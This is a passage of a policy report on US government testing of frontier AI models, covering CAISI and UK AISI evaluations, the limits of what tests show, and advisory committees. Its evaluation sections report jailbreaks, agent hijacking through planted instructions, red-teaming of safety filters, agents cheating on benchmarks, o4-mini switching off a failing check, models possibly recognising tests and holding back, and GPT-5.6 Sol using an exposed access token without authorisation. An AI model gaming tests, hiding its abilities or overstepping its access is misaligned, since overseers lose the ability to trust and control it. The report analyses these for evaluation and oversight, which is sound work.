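The framework's last function is to let developers and officials choose the trusted partners together. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told Homeland Security to help agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. His examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where officials and companies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute patches. Together, these provisions make the order look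 more like a plan to get powerful hacking tools to defenders before attackers have them than like a safety inspection.

That purpose also explains why the benchmarking process covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves a large gap. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could guide someone through making a pathogen would fall below the threshold. Evaluations under CAISI's own agreements also cover biological and chemical risks.

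Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new models. The clause limits only what officials may do under Section 3. The order's general provisions leave intact any authority that agencies have under other laws, so the government could still block a model if one of those laws allowed it. Congress could also create a licensing requirement.

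The order calls for confidentiality and protection of intellectual property when a developer shares a model, but its general provisions prevent anyone from using the order to enforce a right in court. A company whose secrets leaked would have to base its claim on another law or a separate agreement.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026. Two days later, a White House official said that the framework had been complete by the deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) confirmed that it was final but could not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cited people familiar with the plans who said that AI firms including those three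 had not seen the details ahead of a briefing on 4 August. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen an outline but not the final terms.

Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to publish the framework (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read it. An official responded that the administration did not have to "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified. The text was still unavailable on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

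Most of what outsiders know about the contents therefore comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on unnamed people briefed on the White House meetings. In their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two terms. During the 30 days, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict which employees could use it and log who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. The officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which would reduce the problem of testing one model and releasing another.

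These precautions are sensible, and they address developers' fear that a government copy of a model might leak. The reported terms protect the developer's property but do not cover what the government will do with its findings. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026), the White House had not explained before the briefing how it would report results, what metrics it would use or whether any of this would become public.

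The framework excludes open models, and reportedly adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. This fits the Action Plan's support for open models, and the government can download them then anyway. But early access would help most with open models, because nobody can reliably recall weights once people have downloaded them, and users can strip out the safeguards. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after launch, the developer can add a filter or switch the model off. An American developer of open models could still share one early under an agreement with the institute, but not under the June framework.

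It is also unclear how much of the reviewing the institute does. OpenAI said on 3 August that it had asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's AI specialists at the centre of any cybersecurity testing. OpenAI already had an agreement with them, so it had an interest in dealing with people it knew. The reported plan for a review by several agencies falls short of that request, though the institute does have a role, according to CNA's October report. Semafor reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, little may change in practice for a company such as OpenAI, as many of the same testers would look at the same models and the NSA would decide on the label.

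In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised concentrating this power in one office. The NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The article proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. But they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. They might well still catch technical errors.

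The article also calls for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. A hospital chain or a bank that gets a powerful model weeks before its competitors can fix its systems first, but there are no public rules about who qualifies. In August it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

### Who has joined

Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the companies at the 4 August meeting agreed to the proposed arrangement. This appears to be the best public evidence of who takes part, but it is limited. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had been invited, and Nvidia's staff attended. The technology publication The Information reported that Google was also invited, though Google declined to comment. Agreeing to a framework is a much smaller step than handing over a model, and the reports do not show which companies have since handed one over.

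Companies that the White House did not invite would have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they have not seen. Many developers of less advanced systems will probably fall outside it. That is reasonable as long as their models remain less advanced, but a small company that unexpectedly develops a much more capable model may not know that it should contact anyone.

Tom's Hardware reported in May that "every major U.S. frontier AI lab" now took part in the institute's own agreements. That was true only if one excluded Meta, which had released its model Muse Spark in April. On 24 June The Next Web (2026) described Meta as conspicuously outside an arrangement that its rivals had accepted. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta's spokesman, Francis Brennan, said the company was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". Meta does not seem to have announced a signature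 since then, but it may have signed without announcing it, so its status in December 2026 is uncertain.

Meta did sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of these involves giving the government access to a model. Microsoft, which has an agreement with the institute, did not sign the accord.

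In early December the signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. An auditor who has to check a company's internal controls may well see more of its documents than the institute does, but the company hires the auditor, who reports to the company's board.

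## What government tests have found and what a test can show

In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks under fixed conditions and score the results by a rule. The conditions, which matter as much as the tasks, include the version of the model the testers have, the software tools it can use, the number of attempts it gets at each task and the computing power available to the testers.

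People use evaluations to support claims about a model's capabilities, its safeguards, and whether it is safe to release. A capability claim is that the model can or cannot do something, such as find a security hole in a browser. A safeguard claim is that the model refuses to help criminals even when they try to trick it. The public mostly wants to know whether the model is safe to release, but even the best tests of its capabilities and safeguards are not enough to determine that.

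Suppose testers find that a model solves a third of a set of hacking problems and that well-known tricks usually defeat its safeguards. Releasing it might still be fairly safe if criminals can already get the same help from older models. Now suppose another model is far better at hacking but resists every trick the testers try. Releasing it could be reckless if the developer publishes the weights, because users could then remove the safeguards, but reasonable if the developer offers it only to twenty banks.

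Judging whether to release a model requires knowing who would get it, what those people can already do, how well their potential victims can defend themselves, and how quickly the developer would notice misuse. It also requires deciding how much risk the model's benefits justify, which is outside a laboratory's role.

### The joint tests of 2024

AISI and UK AISI published two joint evaluations in late 2024 of American models they had tested before release. In both technical reports, they warned readers not to treat the results as an indication of whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

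The first model was Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes ran separate tests and gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI published the findings four weeks later in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

For the hacking test, AISI used 40 public problems from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of text. Claude solved 13 (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%), a difference too small to show that either model was better at hacking. In another test, models had to improve the speed or quality of a machine-learning program, on a scale where 100% was the best improvement people had achieved. Claude averaged 57%, and the best comparison model 48%.

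The biology results depended heavily on whether Claude had tools. AISI asked it multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every category but one, which involved reading tables in research papers. With bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. If AISI had tested Claude only without tools, it would have underestimated what a user with ordinary scientific software could do.

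AISI also tested Claude's safeguards with harmful requests from a public collection. Another AI model graded each reply for helpfulness from 1 to 5, after AISI had checked its grading against 50 replies that people had marked (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). When AISI made the requests directly, 98% of the replies got a 1. When it used four jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, at least half of the replies to each scored 4 or 5. An AI grader can recognise a detailed and well-organised answer more easily than it can assess whether the instructions would work, so these scores are better evidence that the safeguards failed than that the replies were dangerous.

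Claude's safeguards were therefore weak against people who knew how to get around them, while its hacking ability was about the same as that of models already on the market. Anthropic's decision to release it was defensible on those results, but the same safeguards on a much more capable model would have been alarming.

The second joint evaluation covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. AISI used the same 40 hacking problems and gave each model ten attempts at each problem. o1 solved 45% of the problems at least once, against 35% for the best comparison model. Averaged over all attempts, o1's success rate was 35% and the best comparison model's was 30%, according to the technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). An attacker who can easily retry should be judged by the higher figures, and an attacker whose first failure will set off an alarm should be judged by the lower ones.

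The institutes tested an early version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, and they acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the summary by US AISI and UK AISI, gives o1's score on one set of British hacking tasks as 36%, but the technical report gives it as 46%.

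### DeepSeek and the Commerce Secretary

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a much more political evaluation. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including public ones and private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the results.

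The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also found that one American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. It also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

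The most striking results concerned agent hijacking, which NIST defines as planting malicious instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email or a website, so that the agent abandons its user's task. CAISI found that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

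"Twelve times" is a ratio, so it doesn't show how often any of the agents were hijacked. The rates could have been 1% and 12%, or 8% and 96%. The American average must have been about 8% or lower, since no agent can be hijacked more than 100% of the time.

When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A difference that large would be hard to explain as noise. These figures apply to requests made with a jailbreak, so they don't mean that R1-0528 would comply as often without one.

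TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that CAISI used locally run weights rather than the developers' own services, so the test did not cover any extra filters on DeepSeek's own service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) later noted that its evaluations of Chinese models might give different results if run through the companies' services, especially on security and safeguards. The 2025 results are therefore most relevant to businesses that run DeepSeek's models themselves.

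CAISI concluded that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to application developers, consumers and national security. In the same press release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went much further. He said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

The capability scores support Lutnick's first statement only in part. CAISI reprinted many of them in December 2025, next to those of a newer Chinese model. DeepSeek V3.1 was far behind GPT-5 on the 40-problem hacking benchmark, scoring 40% to GPT-5's 73.5%. But on a broad test of academic knowledge, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 89% and GPT-5 scored 89.8%. On one set of competition mathematics problems, DeepSeek V3.1 beat Opus 4 by 77.6% to 66.7%.

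His second statement covers all foreign AI, but CAISI had tested only three models, all from one company. The security results justify keeping untrusted email away from an agent built on R1-0528, but they are a poor basis for judging a French model or even the next Chinese one.

### Later tests of Chinese models

The newer model in the December 2025 table was Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American models at hacking and software engineering. Its censorship depended on the language of the question. It agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English.

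In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) tried to express the gap between the two countries as a length of time. It used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

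1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. CAISI fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task where DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek's model was roughly level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

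The method reduces a model to a single number, which hides some large differences between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one set of mathematics problems, but DeepSeek solved an estimated 32% of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. An official worried about cyberattacks should look at the hacking score rather than the average.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested that V4 Pro was only about two months behind. The difference came largely from the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek reported the tests it preferred, while CAISI committed to a list before seeing the results and included some non-public tests. This is a good argument for having government testers, since a developer can publish accurate scores and still leave a misleading impression. CAISI also found that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which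 does not fit well with the 2025 story about cost.

Findings about a model's safeguards can depend heavily on how requests are worded, as CAISI's tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 show. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits and didn't mention crime, so an attacker who hid their purpose would presumably get the same help.

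The hijacking results for GLM-5.2 had a similar weakness. None of the publicly available attacks that CAISI used succeeded. When CAISI used software that kept searching for attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted better than other open models but less well than closed American ones. Resisting public attacks is a minimum standard, because a serious attacker would also keep adjusting their attacks.

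The most recent of these published evaluations is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026). The testers placed Kimi K3, Moonshot's new model, in a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. A full attack on the network had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts.

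The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own, once somebody told it to and gave it a way in. They also said the simulation was easier than reality because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route open.

### Weaknesses that developers fixed

Some of the institute's most useful work on safeguards has produced no public scores. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how both institutes attacked several versions of the company's classifiers, the separate filters that check for jailbreaks, before and after it deployed them on models such as Claude Opus 4.

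The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the filters missed them. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. It restructured its safeguards in response to one attack, because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones working. Anthropic had given the testers unprotected and fully protected versions of its models, internal documents on its safeguards, and the filters' scores for each message. Testers could use the scores to see whether a change to an attack had brought it closer to success.

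On the same day, OpenAI described its joint work with the two institutes in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). According to NIST, OpenAI also made concrete security improvements as a result of the research and tests.

These accounts come from the companies and the institute's parent agency, which all benefit if the collaboration looks successful. Anthropic gives no figures for how much harder its filters are to defeat now, and it usually credits the American and British testers together, so CAISI's contribution is hard to judge. But the basic story is believable, because companies rarely volunteer that outsiders broke their defences. These accounts are also the clearest evidence that voluntary testing can make a product safer. A developer can repair a specific hole that testers find, but can't tell what to repair from a score of 45% on a hacking benchmark.

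### A lopsided public record

Only a few of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by May 2026 are public. NIST's main published evaluations of particular models, including two that came out after that count, are these:

| Model tested | Developer's country | Date of report | When the institute tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | United States | November 2024 | Before release |
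| o1 | United States | December 2024 | Before release |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | September 2025 | After release |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 tests, December report | After release |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | May 2026 | After release |
| GLM-5.2 | China | July 2026 | After release |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | After launch, shortly before the planned release of its weights |

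The institute does not seem to have published a full evaluation of an American model since December 2024. One reason is that an American developer that disliked a published result could stop sharing its next model. CAISI does not run that risk with DeepSeek, because it can test open-weight models without the developer's permission and has no agreement with DeepSeek to protect or commercial secrets to keep. The Action Plan also told CAISI to publish its evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI published two reports dated July despite the administration's reported halt to publication in June 2026.

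The public can therefore read a good deal about the weaknesses of Chinese models but very little about those of the models most Americans use. A reader who relied only on the reports published since 2025 would get the impression that dangerous AI is mainly a Chinese problem, whatever the unpublished results were. Those results aren't necessarily bad, and the ratio of published to unpublished tests is only approximate, since CAISI may have counted several versions of one model separately.

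The comparisons include some information about American models. For instance, the GLM-5.2 report gives scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with its outer layer of safeguards switched off. Mythos scored 57.2 on a benchmark for building exploits, against 21.4 for GLM-5.2. The report describes GLM-5.2's failure to refuse such work, but it also shows that an American model was much better at it. CAISI left Mythos out of the safeguard tests, however, so the comparison tables provide little evidence of how hard Mythos is to misuse.

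### What fifty failures can show

Suppose testers ask a model to break into a particular practice server, and it fails in all 50 attempts. Those failures would not prove that the model cannot do it.

Let p be the model's true chance of success on each attempt, and assume that the attempts are independent. The chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. If p were 1%, this would be about 61%, so a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts would usually pass the test without a single success. To find the largest p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set the chance of 50 failures to 5%:

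(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

After 50 failures in a row, the true success rate could still be as high as 5.8%. If it were any higher, 50 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. In general, after n attempts without success, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by n.

Even a 5.8% success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker can try repeatedly. At that rate, someone who tried 50 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper limit on the success rate to 1%, testers would need about 300 attempts without a success, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. If each attempt is a simulated attack that takes hours, a small office will struggle to run that many.

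In the Kimi K3 evaluation, the model was tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. By the same arithmetic, zero out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%, if the flaws are treated as a random sample of similar ones. The result clearly shows that Kimi K3 was far weaker than the best models, but it does not rule out that the model could sometimes succeed.

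Small samples leave the success rate just as uncertain when an attempt succeeds. Kimi K3 completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, and a standard 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Still, that one success shows that the model can complete the attack, despite the nine failures.

### Errors that more attempts don't fix

The calculation assumes that the test measures the right thing and that the only problem is too few attempts. If the test is flawed, running it 3,000 times will give a precise but wrong answer.

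Testers can make a model look less capable than it is by prompting it badly. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a short prompt, recommended by Z.ai, that told the model how to lay out its answers. Without the prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower. Building good software for an agent that has to work for hours is much harder than writing a few lines about formatting. In the 2024 tests, the institutes had limited time with the models and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. They expected users to find better techniques after release. A failure in a government test is therefore weaker evidence than a success, because somebody else may know how to get better results from the model.

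Other mistakes make a model look more capable than it is. CAISI used an AI tool to search records of its earlier tests for cheating, and NIST published the results in late 2025. Some agents had solved hacking problems by finding the answers on the internet. In another test, an agent was supposed to take a server offline by exploiting a particular flaw. It overloaded the server instead, and the automatic scoring counted this as a success. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five coding tasks without properly fixing the bug, in one case by switching off the check that had been failing. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most benchmarks, though attempts were much more common. The tool could also have missed some cases.

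Answers to public benchmarks can also end up in a model's training data, and the model can then reproduce a solution it could not have worked out. CAISI has built private tests partly for this reason, but outsiders cannot check the test questions for mistakes.

A model may also recognise that it is in a test. The simulated network in the Kimi K3 evaluation had no defenders and a convenient route to the target, which a capable model might well recognise as artificial. Testers would then underestimate its abilities if it held back, or overestimate its safeguards if it behaved unusually well. These errors are especially hard to detect because the model could give the same reassuring answer in every attempt. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, compare behaviour in obvious and less obvious tests, and read the model's reasoning where the developer allows it, but none of these methods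 is certain to work.

The version tested may also differ from the product people use. The o1 that AISI examined lacked some safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version, and it had faults in using tools that OpenAI could fix later. After release, developers continue to update a model and customers connect it to new software, so test results from September may be a poor guide to the product in December, even if it has the same name.

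Agents are also difficult to test because they can do harm while producing a good result. Suppose a company asks an agent to repair its billing software. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, uses it to copy the customer database to an outside server for testing, and then fixes the bug. The agent would pass a test that checks only whether the billing software works.

OpenAI reported that during a UK AISI cyber evaluation, its model GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions while looking for a way into the simulated target, including using an access token that another laboratory's agent had left exposed. Scoring only whether the model captured the flag would not have revealed this behaviour. To catch it, testers have to examine every step an agent takes, and a long run may have thousands. No small team can read them all for every model, so testers need other AI models to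 search the records, and those models can miss things too.

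## Advisory committees with industry members

A test result is useful only if an official decides what to do about it, and officials often ask the companies for help with that decision. In 2024 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic sat on a committee that advised the Secretary of Homeland Security, but they had no vote on what the department did.

Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) of 1972, advisory committees make recommendations, and the President or federal officers decide what to do about them. Congress or the President can give a committee more than an advisory role, but must do so explicitly.

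### What FACA requires

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) after agencies had accumulated many committees, some of them dominated by the industries the agencies dealt with. The act applies to groups that Congress, the President or an agency sets up or uses to get collective advice from people outside the government.

A committee cannot meet until it has a filed charter that states its purpose, the official it reports to, its expected cost and how often it will meet. The committee expires after two years unless an official renews it or Congress has set a different term.

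FACA requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in its points of view but doesn't specify how to measure balance. A committee on chip exports with nine chip executives and one critic looks lopsided, but the act doesn't set how many critics it would need. Judges have also disagreed about whether courts can enforce the requirement at all.

An advisory committee must normally meet in public after giving notice in the Federal Register, keep detailed minutes and let the public see its papers. A federal officer attends every meeting and can end it. Agencies may close a meeting to protect classified information or trade secrets, both of which often come up in discussions of frontier models. Subcommittees can usually draft in private, as long as the full committee then discusses their work.

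The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) followed these rules when it considered a report on AI in scientific research on 23 April 2024. It livestreamed the meeting, so anyone could watch the members discuss the report before they sent it to President Biden. PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2025) record who chaired the meeting and how Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, introduced the subject.

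### Groups outside the act

FACA covers collective advice, so an official who asks ten companies for ten separate opinions has not created an advisory committee, even if all ten are in the same room. The White House's August 2026 briefing for AI companies on its testing framework probably fell outside the act for this reason.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) does not cover a task force made up only of federal employees, however often its members talk to industry. The institute's TRAINS Taskforce is an example. The members of such a task force are the people an advisory committee would advise, so they can go back to their agencies and carry out what they have agreed. The disadvantage is that FACA gives the public no right to attend the task force's meetings or read its minutes.

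The Super Intelligence Force is a harder case because two of its participants, Condoleezza Rice and David Sacks, come from outside the government. The leading precedent involves Vice President Dick Cheney's 2001 energy task force. Judicial Watch and the Sierra Club sued for its records, arguing that industry lobbyists had participated so fully that they had become members. In 2005 a federal appeals court ruled that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto over the group's decisions. If Rice and Sacks only join in the discussion, FACA probably doesn't apply to the Force. Press accounts of the Force's charter don't make clear whether they can vote.

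Congress has also let some departments exempt advisory committees from FACA. Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act of 2002 gives the Secretary of Homeland Security this power but requires the Secretary to publish an exempted committee's purpose and membership.

### The Homeland Security board

Biden's 2023 order on AI directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board under Section 871 of the Homeland Security Act. That section lets the Secretary exempt advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires open meetings. The department seems to have used the exemption, which would have let members discuss weaknesses in power grids or hospitals in private.

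In April 2024 Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members to the board. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia, and the heads of companies that might depend on AI in critical infrastructure, such as Delta Air Lines. Civil rights leaders, academics, a governor and a mayor also joined. The mix was sensible because a developer may know how its model fails but know little about how that failure would affect an airport.

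The board helped the department produce a voluntary framework, published in November 2024, which divided responsibilities among cloud providers, developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. The framework recommended, for instance, that developers support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to critical infrastructure.

It is hard to find a developer that agreed to government testing because of the framework. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their testing agreements with AISI three months before it came out. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed theirs in May 2026, more than fifteen months after the board ended, and alarm over Claude Mythos Preview is a likelier reason. The chief executives on the board may only have endorsed a practice that some of them had already adopted. Their endorsement still has some value because it shows smaller developers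 what their larger rivals consider normal.

The board ended on 20 January 2025, 67 days after the framework appeared. Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the board, and the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended all memberships on the department's advisory committees. Anyone can still follow the framework, but the board can no longer revise it or ask companies whether they have done what it recommends.

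### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee by statute, so a president cannot abolish it by revoking an executive order. The statute is the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of that year's defence authorisation act, according to the House Science Committee (2026). The same law gave NIST its AI functions. The Commerce Secretary appoints the committee's members, who advise the President. FACA applies to the committee, except for the two-year expiry rule.

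The first 27 members joined the committee in 2022. They included employees of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and Anthropic, as well as academics and people from nonprofit groups. The committee drew mostly on specialists and policy staff rather than chief executives, unlike the Homeland Security board.

In late 2023 the committee recommended that the government improve its monitoring of AI risks by collecting reports of adverse events, as regulators already do for medicines. A doctor who reports one patient's strange reaction may not know that forty other doctors have seen the same thing, but an agency that receives all the reports can notice the pattern.

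No general federal system for AI incidents followed. The Super Intelligence Force started work on one almost three years later, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The committee had identified the gap early, but officials acted only after incidents they could not ignore, and there is little sign that they were following the committee's advice.

The committee still exists in law, and is listed in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, a copy of the definitions in the relevant chapter of the U.S. Code. But it has been much less visible since January 2025. Even with a place in the statute, it can do little unless the Commerce Secretary fills its seats and someone in the White House wants its reports.

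### The consortium

NIST's research consortium has far more industry members than any of the committees, but it is not an advisory committee under FACA. Each member signs a cooperative research agreement with NIST, then works on technical problems or comments on drafts. If NIST asked the 280 or so members to vote on which models the government should test, the consortium would start to resemble an advisory committee, and NIST would probably need a charter and open meetings.

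The AI Safety Institute Consortium's first members in 2024 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, as well as universities and civil-society groups. The clearest recent example of members' contributions is the October 2026 guidance on agent incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA.

According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the guidance groups its practices into five stages, from preparing for an incident to reporting it. Developers should give an agent as little access as its task requires, route its network traffic through a monitored gateway and be able to shut it down quickly. They should expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit mistakes in these defences. Leadership should be satisfied with the precautions before a training run starts or resumes.

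Security engineers can use this advice immediately, and it probably benefited from the input of people who run such agents professionally. But the three agencies wrote the final text, and the public cannot tell which of the members' comments they accepted. No one has shown that a developer changed its practices as a result, though six or seven weeks is a short time for that to happen.

The consortium has lasted longer than the Homeland Security board. It survived a change of president and two changes of name, perhaps because NIST needs outside help with measurement under any president.

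### The President's Council and its risk study

Trump re-established the President's Council in January 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) provided for up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, and gave the Council the job of advancing American innovation and competitiveness. The President's science adviser and his AI and crypto czar were to co-chair it. Sacks, the czar at the time, is still a co-chair, alongside Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office.

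Trump appointed the council's first members on 25 March 2026, after a 14-month wait, according to The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026). They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Few members are academic scientists, though the group includes the physicist John Martinis, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2025.

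The first list of Council members included leading figures from Meta and Google but none from OpenAI or xAI; OnMSFT noted the absence of Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Su's and Huang's companies sell chips to most of the developers, which gives them an interest in how fast the whole industry grows. Trump could still fill the remaining seats with people who have no such interests.

Huang's security clearance lapsed when he resigned from Nvidia, and it had not been restored 11 days after he returned as chief executive on 23 November, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang said he wasn't sure if he still has security clearance* (2026). Without a clearance, he could not read the classified parts of any study of AI risks. It is also unclear whether he has remained on the Council throughout.

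The Council is due to write such a study. On 15 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force agreed to commission it, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last topic is the most delicate for the members, because Meta, Google and Nvidia are among the companies whose accountability is in question.

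The Council has no power to demand a developer's records. Its best source may be its own members, who could volunteer what their companies know about agents that misbehaved, though they may not want to, especially if their rivals on the Council would read it. The Council could also ask the institute for its unpublished results, if the testing agreements let the institute share them.

As of early December, the Council does not seem to have published the study or a draft. Because FACA applies to the Council, its members should discuss a finished report in public, except for any classified or commercially secret parts.

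The Council's previous AI report gives some idea of what may happen to this one. In 2024 Biden's Council urged the government to expand the resources it shares with AI researchers. The main example was the National AI Research Resource, a pilot programme that gives scientists computing power they could not otherwise afford. GovCIO's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research* reported the Council's study alongside the pilot's first allocation of computing. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also backed the programme, so the recommendation survived the change of president. But the pilot was already running when the Council endorsed it, and few people oppose cheap computing for scientists. A recommendation to restrict what Meta or Google could do with their models would be a much harder test of the Council's influence.

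### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Force in a social media post on 4 October 2026. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) reproduces most of the post. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who runs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

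The Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and the operators of critical infrastructure. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its other members.

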